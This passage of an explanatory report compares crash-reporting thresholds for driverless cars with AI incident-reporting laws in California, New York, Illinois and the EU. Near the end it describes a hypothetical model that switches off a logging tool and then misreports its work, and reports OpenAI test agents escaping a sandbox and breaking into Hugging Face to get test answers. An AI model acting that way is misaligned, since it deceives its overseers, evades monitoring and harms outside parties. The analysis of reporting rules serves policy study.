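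On a sample restricted to resemble the IIHS one, the model answered "yes" or "maybe" for 26.8% of crashes, against 21.6% for the human coders. The figures are fairly close, but the standards differed slightly. Jang's rubric counts any complaint of pain, while the IIHS authors discounted people who complained and then left. The rubric also counts any crash in which a vehicle struck a pedestrian, while the IIHS authors considered only 6 of their 39 pedestrian crashes reportable or possibly reportable. Some of the gap probably comes from these rules rather than from misreading. The share also depends on the sample, and was 35.6% across all 828 crashes in Jang's 2021–2024 sample.

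Under every definition, crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path and crashes involving only one vehicle each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Jang also found that in rear-end crashes above the objective floor, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind about eight times as often as the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead.

### Tows and empty cars

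Jang's data show that a tow is a poor test of severity for these vehicles. In the full set of 2,450 crashes, only the automated vehicle needed a tow in 791, and the other vehicle did in 159. (The match with the 159 reportable crashes in the IIHS study is a coincidence.) Jang attributes the difference to fleet operators collecting any vehicle that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Damage can't explain the difference, because the automated vehicle was usually standing still when the other one hit it.

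Counting all tows can create differences that aren't real. With all tows included, the share of crashes in which a vehicle was backing up was 10.3 times as high for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained above the severity threshold. The share of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way fell from 2.2 times the human share to about a third of it.

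Minnesota's tow test works for ordinary cars because drivers normally drive home if their car still runs, but an empty robotaxi has nobody to drive it. The state's definition of disabling damage might even include a broken sensor, since it depends on whether the vehicle can leave in its usual way, and a robotaxi usually leaves by driving itself. NHTSA's current order has the same weakness, because a tow still makes a robotaxi crash reportable within five days. Two companies with identical crashes could send NHTSA different numbers of five-day reports because one calls tow trucks more readily.

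Empty cars also complicate the injury test. A collision that would have been reportable because it bruised a passenger's ribs may fall below the threshold if the car is empty. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted as reportable.

Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes above the objective floor injured someone, compared with 66% of human crashes. For driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44%, so Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Jang acknowledges that the adjustment is imperfect, because a robotaxi with a passenger may take different routes at different times of day from one driving back empty.

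Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. Empty seats really do reduce the number of people robotaxis injure, so a count of injuries should reflect them, but they bias estimates of how violent the crashes were. Teoh and colleagues add that the benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis put more traffic on the road.

### Narratives that companies write themselves

Both studies depend on short accounts written by the companies whose cars crashed. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep parts of these accounts confidential, and Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all of them.

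Companies also leave facts out of the narrative that they record elsewhere on the same form. Among 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the model labeled 18 (7.5%) not reportable because the narrative never mentioned the injury. It did the same for 17.9% of crashes with a recorded airbag deployment and 46.3% of those in which the form named a police agency. Jang therefore treats the reportable share as a lower bound. Some of these omissions are easy to correct for. Teoh and colleagues, for instance, looked for airbag deployments anywhere in the report.

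The model also made mistakes. Jang altered 50 narratives in controlled ways to see whether the labels changed when they should. Adding a relevant fact, such as an injury, raised the label at least 94% of the time. But edits that were irrelevant under the rubric still changed the label in about 18% of cases. Changing only the company's name changed the label in 14% of cases, which is worrying for anyone who wants to use the labels to compare companies. Nobody ran the same test on the three IIHS authors, so it is unclear whether human readers would have done better.

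The model's answers also tended to reflect the companies' point of view. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle. Working from the narratives, the model classified only 7 of those crashes that way, even though Jang had instructed it to consider only the contact and not who was at fault. Jang used the recorded contact points instead for the rear-end comparison.

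Companies can interpret even a simple field on the form differently. When no human was in the car, Waymo entered "none" for operator type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searched for driverless crashes by selecting "none" would find 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's.

The most serious known omission came from Cruise. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then started moving again and dragged them about 20 feet. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise filed its one-day report on time, but left the dragging out of both that report and the ten-day report. It first described the dragging in a report on November 3. Cruise had given NHTSA a video of the whole incident before filing the first report, so the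 agency could have seen the dragging, but anyone relying on the first two written reports would not have known about it.

A different reporting threshold would not have prevented this, because the crash was far above the existing one and Cruise did report it. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty, reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them. NHTSA also required the company to report every 90 days how many miles its vehicles had driven in each zip code. Two years later, the agency declined to request this kind of information from other companies.

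## Does a common threshold make the numbers comparable?

A common threshold brings crash rates from different places closer together, but much of the gap can remain. The US Federal Highway Administration tested this in the 1990s with 424,121 police-reported crashes from Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and North Carolina. The researchers recounted the crashes in all four states, including only those in which a vehicle needed a tow or someone was injured or killed.

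Before the recount, Michigan had 5.41 crashes per million vehicle miles on urban two-lane roads and North Carolina had 2.09, a ratio of 2.6, according to FHWA's *Effects of a Towaway Reporting Threshold on Crash Analysis Results* (1998). After the recount, the highest state rate was 2.01 and the lowest was 1.34, a ratio of 1.5. On urban undivided multi-lane roads, the ratio fell from 3.24 to 2.25. The change was smaller on rural roads.

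The tow threshold kept only 51.7% of the crashes, and the share kept varied by crash type. It kept 85% to 98% of crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, about 40% to 60% of rear-end, sideswipe and turning crashes, and 18% to 32% of crashes involving animals, parking or backing up.

A common threshold can make states look more alike than they are, because it excludes a larger share of crashes in some states than in others. On rural two-lane roads, 33% of crashes in Michigan met the tow threshold, against 68% in North Carolina. FHWA suggests that this is because Michigan has many deer collisions, which seldom injure anyone or disable the car. Leaving them out hides a real difference between the states without correcting their reporting.

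An injury threshold would have kept 33.7% of the crashes and hardly narrowed the gap between Michigan and North Carolina. A rough estimate, which multiplies each state's urban crash rate by its share of injury crashes, puts Michigan's injury crash rate at about 1.5 times North Carolina's on two-lane roads and 2.2 times on undivided multi-lane roads. The same method gives 1.7 and 2.3 for the tow threshold.

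FHWA's researchers gave several reasons why the states still differed. Climate, road design, vehicle mix and driver behavior all affect how often people crash, and a fair comparison should show those effects. But police in some states may also have filed reports less consistently than in others. The recount could not correct for that, because serious crashes without a police report were missing from both the original count and the recount.

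### Phoenix and San Francisco

The city figures in the Insurance Institute's study show how much reporting practice can distort a comparison. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo's rates per million miles differed much less between the cities (1.10 in Phoenix and 1.56 in San Francisco) than the human rates did (4.63 and 2.40).

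If those figures were complete, San Francisco's drivers would crash about half as often as Phoenix's. But the injury crash rates were similar, at 1.27 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.33 in Phoenix. Nearly all of the gap is in crashes with no recorded injury, at about 1.1 per million miles in San Francisco and 3.3 in Phoenix.

The states' dollar thresholds probably explain little of this. In these years Arizona law required a full police report only above $2,000, twice California's figure. Teoh and colleagues list Arizona's threshold as $300, which would put many more minor crashes on file in Phoenix. The partial reports that Arizona officers write on smaller crashes may account for some of the gap. A more likely explanation is that police in California often write no report when nobody is hurt. If San Francisco's police had recorded as many crashes per injury crash as Phoenix's did,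 the human rate there would have been about 4.4, and Waymo's advantage would have been 65% instead of 35%.

Counting only injury crashes removes most of the discrepancy without any such assumption. Waymo's advantage becomes about 81% in Phoenix and 76% in San Francisco. These percentages are based on seven Waymo injury crashes in Phoenix and five in San Francisco. Two more in San Francisco would have cut the advantage to 66%. The usual 95% interval for such small counts runs from 62% to 93% in Phoenix and from 43% to 92% in San Francisco, so the agreement between the cities may be partly due to chance.

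Chance is a poor explanation for the original gap, though. Waymo had 31 reportable crashes in Phoenix and 25 in San Francisco, and the interval for Phoenix (66% to 84%) doesn't overlap with the one for San Francisco (4% to 58%).

The mileage figures may also contribute to the gap between the two cities' human crash rates. Official estimates of human driving fell by 18% in Phoenix in 2024 and rose by 29% in San Francisco, while the number of crashes barely changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. Leaving out 2024 narrows the gap, but Phoenix's rate is still about 1.7 times San Francisco's. A mileage error also can't explain why 53% of San Francisco's police-reported crashes injured someone, compared with 29% of Phoenix's, because those shares don't depend on mileage.

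A more serious objection is that "San Francisco" in these tables includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) used San Francisco County alone, which had about a tenth of the region's driving. Its authors work for Waymo, but their figures for human drivers come from state crash records. Human drivers had 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 4.31 in Phoenix's county. For injury crashes, the rates were 3.98 and 1.24. In these figures, the two places differ more at the injury threshold, where the ratio between their rates is 3.2, than at the police-reported threshold, where it is 1.4.

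The table shows the Insurance Institute's figures beside those Waymo now publishes, which run to June 2026. Waymo weights the human rates toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the injury rates to allow for unreported crashes.

| Outcome | Human rate, Phoenix | Human rate, San Francisco | Waymo's advantage, Phoenix | Waymo's advantage, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
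| All police-reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | 4.63 | 2.40 | 76% | 35% |
| Injury crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.33 | 1.27 | 81% | 76% |
| Injury crashes (Waymo) | 1.95 | 6.71 | 71% | 90% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 1.32 | 1.93 | 77% | 84% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.10 | 0.39 | 90% | 94% |

The near-equal injury rates in the Insurance Institute's tables therefore depend heavily on where the researchers drew the boundary around San Francisco. Within the city, much of the higher injury rate is probably real, because police are less likely to miss serious injuries, and the rates of those differ by about four to one. Airbag crash rates differ by only about 1.5 to one, perhaps because a car can badly hurt a pedestrian or cyclist without setting off an airbag.

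Even so, San Francisco has unusually few recorded damage-only crashes for every injury crash, whichever boundary one uses. Dense streets full of pedestrians may account for some of that and missing police reports for the rest, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

### Why Waymo changed its measures

On June 12, 2025, Waymo removed police-reported crashes, the comparison most affected by this problem, from its public safety page, but kept the results in a downloadable file. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) said that it wanted to focus on the most severe outcomes, and that California's systematic underreporting of damage-only crashes made the state's police-reported rates harder to compare with those of other places.

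In September 2025, Waymo also announced that it would stop comparing its cars with human drivers on crashes with any damage or injury. It had already described the human figures as the "least trustworthy benchmark available", and the federal regulator had since changed what companies must report. Whether a company has to report a minor crash now depends partly on which vehicle hit the other. No set of human crash records follows that rule, so Waymo had no comparable human figures.

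The page now shows injury crashes, airbag deployments and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Dropping police-reported crashes favors Waymo, because its advantage in the study by Kusano and colleagues was 55% on those crashes and 85% on injury crashes. But the company's reasons for the change are sound, and anyone can still download the police-reported figures.

Airbag deployments are a particularly useful measure for comparing robotaxis with ordinary cars because an airbag deploys in an empty Waymo just as it does in an occupied one. Counting deployments therefore avoids the bias that empty seats introduce into injury counts. It also doesn't depend on an officer's estimate of damage or a driver's complaint of pain.

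### Fewer crashes and later warnings

Severe outcomes are also rare. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its published figures imply about 180 injury crashes over that distance, about 80 crashes in which an airbag went off and three that seriously injured or killed someone. At the same rates, a company that had driven 5 million miles would expect three injury crashes, one or two airbag crashes and most likely no serious injuries. With so few crashes expected, an unusually dangerous small fleet could easily have the same counts as a safe one.

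The loss is also large across the industry. Jang had 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 to compare with human drivers' crashes, but only 103 of them set off an airbag or caused at least a minor visible injury.

A high threshold also removes evidence that could prevent later crashes. FHWA's *A Review of the Impacts of the Towaway Reporting Threshold* (2001) gave 12 North Carolina road engineers diagrams of crashes at seven sites. Each engineer saw every site twice, once with all reported crashes and once with only those that met the tow threshold. The researchers shuffled the diagrams and did not explain the purpose beforehand. The engineers marked 126 patterns as serious and probably fixable on the full diagrams, but only 75 on the diagrams without the minor crashes.

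One engineer found six serious problems on a site's full diagram but only one on the reduced version. Patterns of rear-end and sideswipe crashes were especially likely to disappear from the reduced version. Some of these patterns have cheap remedies, such as retiming a traffic signal.

The tow threshold also changed the state's list of dangerous places. Of the 200 highest-ranked intersections, 101 fell out of the top 200, and the one ranked 11th dropped off the list entirely.

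This doesn't prove that the longer records lead to safer roads. FHWA's researchers considered the possibility that minor crashes are mostly noise, and that dropping them would help engineers concentrate on the deadly ones. They could not tell whether keeping or dropping minor crashes would do more good, because that would take years of follow-up after the repairs. At one intersection, the engineers marked 20 serious patterns without the minor crashes and 16 with them. Still, the researchers argued for keeping the minor reports and making them cheaper to collect, partly because something as small as a seat belt can determine whether a crash is harmless or fatal.

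FHWA's 1998 study also notes that a tow threshold can make it hard to evaluate measures that make crashes less severe. Suppose a better guardrail turns a crash that would have broken someone's leg into one that only dents a door. That crash may go unrecorded because no car needs towing. Engineers would then see the crashes in which the guardrail failed but not those in which it worked, so they could not evaluate it properly.

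Reports can be collected at one threshold and compared at a higher one. FHWA could recount four states' crashes this way because police had recorded the milder ones and noted whether a vehicle needed a tow. If police had recorded only the more severe crashes, FHWA could not have added the milder ones later. A low reporting threshold, with severity recorded on every report, therefore keeps the early warnings and still allows a stricter comparison later, but people have to file and read more reports. FHWA estimated that North Carolina would save $682,000 a year by dropping about 34,100 minor crash reports, assuming $20 per report.

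### Adjusting for unreported crashes

Researchers can also keep the minor crashes and estimate how many are missing. If police records contain a known share of all crashes, the correction is simple:

> estimated crashes = reported crashes ÷ (1 − share unreported)

Kusano and colleagues used federal estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of damage-only crashes go unreported, so they multiplied human injury crashes by about 1.5 and damage-only crashes by 2.5. This raised the human rate in Phoenix from 4.31 police-reported crashes per million miles to an estimated 9.43 crashes of any kind, and in San Francisco from 5.86 to 10.49.

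The method applies the national estimates of 32% and 60% to both cities, so it assumes that people in each leave the same share of crashes unreported and can't correct for any extra underreporting in San Francisco. It also leaves the ratio between the cities' injury rates unchanged, since both get the same multiplier. If San Francisco had as many damage-only crashes for every injury crash as Phoenix, its adjusted rate would be about 30 instead of 10.49. Waymo acknowledges evidence that underreporting varies from place to place.

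In another study, cars in San Francisco, mostly ride-hailing vehicles, carried recording equipment. Kusano and colleagues report that these cars had 64.9 crashes per million miles, about six times the adjusted police figure. The recordings may have captured light contacts that no driver would think of as a crash, so the two figures probably have different minimum severities. Without a defined minimum, it is hard to say what the adjusted figure estimates. Kusano and colleagues called their comparison of all crashes inconclusive for this reason.

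The national estimates are also uncertain. Waymo's safety page gives the unreported share of damage-only crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, citing the same federal study for both. The higher figure would raise the multiplier from 2.5 to 3.3. Waymo's confidence intervals do not include this kind of uncertainty, because the estimate combines several sources and has no simple margin of error.

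Teoh and colleagues also point out that adding unreported human crashes makes the comparison fair only if those crashes resemble the minor ones that driverless-car companies have to report. If the companies report lighter bumps than people remember or mention in a survey, the human total will still be too low. This is partly why the Insurance Institute's researchers instead removed the driverless crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

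The adjustment is least likely to mislead where it is small. Waymo still applies the 32% correction to human injury crashes, and reports that its cars have 82% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. Without the correction, the figure would be about 74%. In Phoenix it would fall from 71% to 58%. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported airbag or serious-injury crashes, partly because no one has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported. Any crashes missing from the human records would make Waymo's advantage on those measures look smaller than it is.

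## What must AI developers report under current laws?

Crash-reporting rules all start from the same event, a vehicle hitting something. AI incident laws have no equivalent, so each one has to list the kinds of event that must be reported. As of December 2026, three US states share one list and the European Union has another, and the two overlap little.

### California's four critical safety incidents

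SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It binds "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
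- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information that is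 publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

Under these rules, whether a developer must report an incident depends on the kind of event as well as the harm, so the rules don't set a single cutoff on a severity scale. A developer must file a report if a model escapes its control and one person breaks a finger as a result. But the developer may have nothing to report if a poisoner uses the same model's advice to kill 40 people, because the model was under control, nobody stole it, and 40 deaths fall short of the figure for a catastrophe. A similar rule for crashes would require a report for some minor injuries but not for some pile-ups.

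The definition also leaves out most near misses. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident. Legislators amended the bill to narrow some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Only the category for deceptive models covers events before anyone is harmed.

Developers have 15 days to report after discovering a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. A developer who learned that thieves were about to use its stolen model in an attack would have no duty under this law to warn anyone until the attack had injured somebody. (It would presumably call the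 police anyway.)

Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default. They could alert the state to some near misses, but they are confidential and describe risks in general, so nobody can use them to count incidents.

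The public will see little of what developers report. The incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor anonymized yearly summaries. These cover only incidents the office has reviewed and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

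### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's four kinds of incident word for word, along with the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

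Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on the same day and uses the same definition. Both states keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger but cut the ordinary deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

The states also start the clock at different moments. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. (New York adds that a firm determination also starts the clock.)

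Suppose an engineer finds worrying logs on March 1, and the company confirms on March 20 that its model caused an injury. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the reports to New York and Illinois are due by March 4. California's report is due by March 16 if the company "discovered" the incident when the engineer found the logs, or by April 4 if it discovered the incident only when it confirmed the cause. Developers who operate in all three states will probably work to the shortest deadline, so California may receive most of its reports early.

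A single incident could therefore be reported to four offices: Cal OES, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois. New York's first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2028, and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. Because all three states' summaries are anonymized, a reader who adds up their totals may count the same incident three times. Unlike the researchers who removed the duplicate Cruise reports, that reader will have no company names to match.

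New York and Illinois can each seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones have the same duty to report.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. A framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow it. An auditor could therefore find that a developer has no working method for spotting incidents, even though the audit doesn't directly cover the duty to report them.

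### Federal proposals

Congress has not created a general duty for frontier developers to report incidents, though proposals such as the FRONTIER Act are pending. The three state laws already let each state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that follows the designated federal standards then also satisfies the state's reporting duty.

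This would reduce the paperwork but might not produce a single national threshold. A federal rule could be stricter than the state ones, and a developer could choose whether to use it. Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits, while New York requires a copy of every report a developer files under the federal rule. A federal rule without audits might therefore replace California's form but not Illinois's.

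### The EU's four serious incidents

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for "high-risk" AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants, assess people's credit or act as safety components in products such as medical devices. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to report any "serious incident".

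An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

None of these has a numerical minimum. A single hospital patient can be enough. Based on the wording alone, a single applicant whom a hiring tool rejects because of her ethnicity can be enough too. No US state's definition mentions discrimination.

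Providers must report an incident once they establish that their system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider can file an incomplete report first and finish it later. Reports go to the market surveillance authority, a national product safety regulator, in the country where the incident occurred.

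### Draft guidance on what "serious" means

The AI Act told the European Commission to issue guidance on these reports by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft eight weeks late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Companies had until November 7, 2025, to comment, and the law firm Latham & Watkins wrote that the final version was expected to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

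The draft explains "serious harm" to health in terms close to those of EU medical-device law. Such harm includes a life-threatening illness or injury, a temporary or permanent impairment of the body, and a hospital stay. This test is reasonably practical because hospitals record admissions, so two companies would usually agree on whether one had taken place.

The draft also defines indirect causation broadly. If an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on it and the patient receives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly led to the harm, even though the doctor made the final decision. But the provider may never learn of the mistake, and if it does, it still has to judge whether the doctor would have made the same mistake without the software. The guidance can't settle that in advance, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

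### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

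The duty to report serious incidents is in a different chapter of the Act, which the regulation did not postpone. *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology laws, therefore lists the duty as in force since August 2, 2026.

For now, the duty to report serious incidents probably applies to almost nobody. The postponed rules include the article that determines which systems are high-risk, so until it applies, it is hard to say which providers have the duty. The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that has sold the same hiring tool since 2025 could keep selling it in 2029 without having to report a serious incident. The main exception is for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030.

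Organizations that use a high-risk system will also have to tell its provider about serious incidents, but this duty has been postponed too. Until it applies, a provider may learn of an incident only if a customer chooses to mention it.

The regulation also changed who receives some of the reports. When a company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, it will generally report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, instead of to a national regulator. The same applies to high-risk systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office then passes the information to the country where the provider is based. This should make reports slightly easier to compare, because one office will read many that would otherwise have gone to up to 27 countries.

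### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A different EU duty already applies to the companies that SB 53 covers, and to some others. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. A company whose largest model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train may therefore have to report incidents to the AI Office but not to California.

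The Act sets no number of days for these reports, and its definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, while this duty concerns models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills both gaps for the companies that sign it. Signatories send a first report within a period that depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
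|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

These periods run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. This resembles the two-stage reporting that Wei and Heim suggested.

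The tiers determine how fast a company must report a serious incident, but the threshold for what counts as one is the same in every tier. The deadlines don't follow severity very closely. A disrupted power grid has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because other countries and companies may need to react quickly.

If someone steals a model's weights and has not yet used them, the Code requires a signatory to tell the EU's AI Office within five days, but none of the three US states requires a report. The Code doesn't require companies to report ordinary near misses, but it does ask them to include in a serious incident report any related pattern they have noticed, such as data on near misses.

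The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that hasn't signed must still report without undue delay, but it can dispute how long that allows. The Commission has published a reporting template for these models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

It is less clear how many incidents the duty will cover. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

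### The rules side by side

The table compares the rules. The three states share a column because they differ only in their dates, deadlines and recipients.

| | California, New York and Illinois | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | California since January 2026; the others from January 2027 | Since August 2026 on paper, but with little effect before December 2027 | Since August 2025 |
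| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of the systems | Providers of the models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations |
| Type of harm | Death or bodily injury after weight theft or loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer | Death or serious harm to health; disrupted infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code |
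| Numerical bar | For catastrophic harm only: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | None | None |
| Near misses | Only deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not covered | Not reportable alone; the Code asks for related patterns |
| Causal link | The theft or loss of control must result in the injury; for a catastrophe, the model must contribute materially | Direct or indirect; a reasonable likelihood is enough | Direct or indirect |
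| Deadline | California 15 days; New York and Illinois 72 hours; all 24 hours for imminent danger | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Cal OES; New York's Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | National regulator, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
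| Publication | Anonymized yearly summaries, first due in 2027 (California), 2028 (New York) and 2029 (Illinois) | No public summary required | No public summary required |

Nothing in the table is comparable to the police-reportable crash. The American threshold for catastrophes is too high to produce useful numbers. The European one is low enough, but it depends on the word "serious", and nobody has to publish the numbers.

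### Same words, different judgments

California, New York and Illinois define a reportable AI incident identically, which American states never managed for reportable crashes. Their counts may still not be comparable, because none of the three laws defines "loss of control", "deceptive techniques", "bodily injury" or "materially increased", so each developer has to decide what these terms mean.

A hypothetical developer uses a model to maintain its own software. The model switches off a logging tool that is slowing its work, then writes in its summary that it changed nothing beyond its assigned task. One company's safety team might call this a deceptive technique that subverted monitoring, while another company's team might call it a clumsy shortcut and an inaccurate summary.

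Even if both companies call the incident deception, they still have to decide whether it demonstrates a materially increased risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. There is no agreed way to measure that increase, so one company could file a report and the other could decide not to, without either clearly breaking the law.

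The exception for tests, which covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", also needs interpretation. If a model deceives its developer during an ordinary test of coding ability, the exception doesn't seem to apply, because nobody designed the test to provoke deception. A developer who treats all testing as exempt would report fewer incidents than one who reads the exception narrowly.

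The figures of 50 people and $1 billion are less objective than they look because they apply to a "single incident". If the same flaw in a model leads to serious injuries in 60 separate places over a month, a developer could count one incident or 60, and only a count of one would exceed the threshold. The laws include intangible property but give no method for valuing it, although they exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares from property damage.

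Causation leaves even more room for disagreement. A developer has to decide whether its model contributed "materially" to an attack that might have succeeded without it, and whether the model's advice was already available elsewhere in similar form. In Europe, it has to decide whether a harm followed "indirectly" from its system. Lawyers at two companies could disagree in good faith about the same facts, and each would have some reason to prefer the answer that avoids a report.

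New York's new office may write rules to implement the RAISE Act, and it could use them to narrow these gaps by defining some of the undefined terms. But if the other two states don't follow, the identical definitions will start to mean different things in different states.

Such judgments are hard even when the events are familiar. The Insurance Institute's researchers had only one question to answer about each crash, and still marked 79 of 736 "maybe". AI developers have to answer vaguer questions about unfamiliar events, and each company judges only its own incidents.

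Those researchers could read the reports of the crashes they marked "no". Nobody outside an AI company will see the equivalent for AI incidents, because under the state AI laws the developer applies the threshold before it files anything. Developers are asked on the form to explain why an incident qualifies, but no one asks them to list the incidents they decided did not qualify. If a company sends no reports, the state can't tell whether it had no incidents or interpreted the definition too narrowly to include them.

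The laws in California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against employees who assess these risks and report violations, but New York's act contains no such protection. Members of the public can also report incidents in all three states. The states must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so nobody is obliged to read a report from an outsider who thinks a developer has misjudged an incident.

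## Which recent AI incidents would cross these thresholds?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. In these tests, the developer asks a model to break into a practice target to find out how good it is at hacking.

California's regulator has publicly given a verdict on one of these incidents, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The other verdicts below come from comparing the published facts with the wording of the laws, and a regulator could disagree.

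### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its test in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

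Nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack, which rules out two of California's four kinds of critical safety incident, including loss of control. There is also no sign that it caused anywhere near the $1 billion in damage that would make it a catastrophe.

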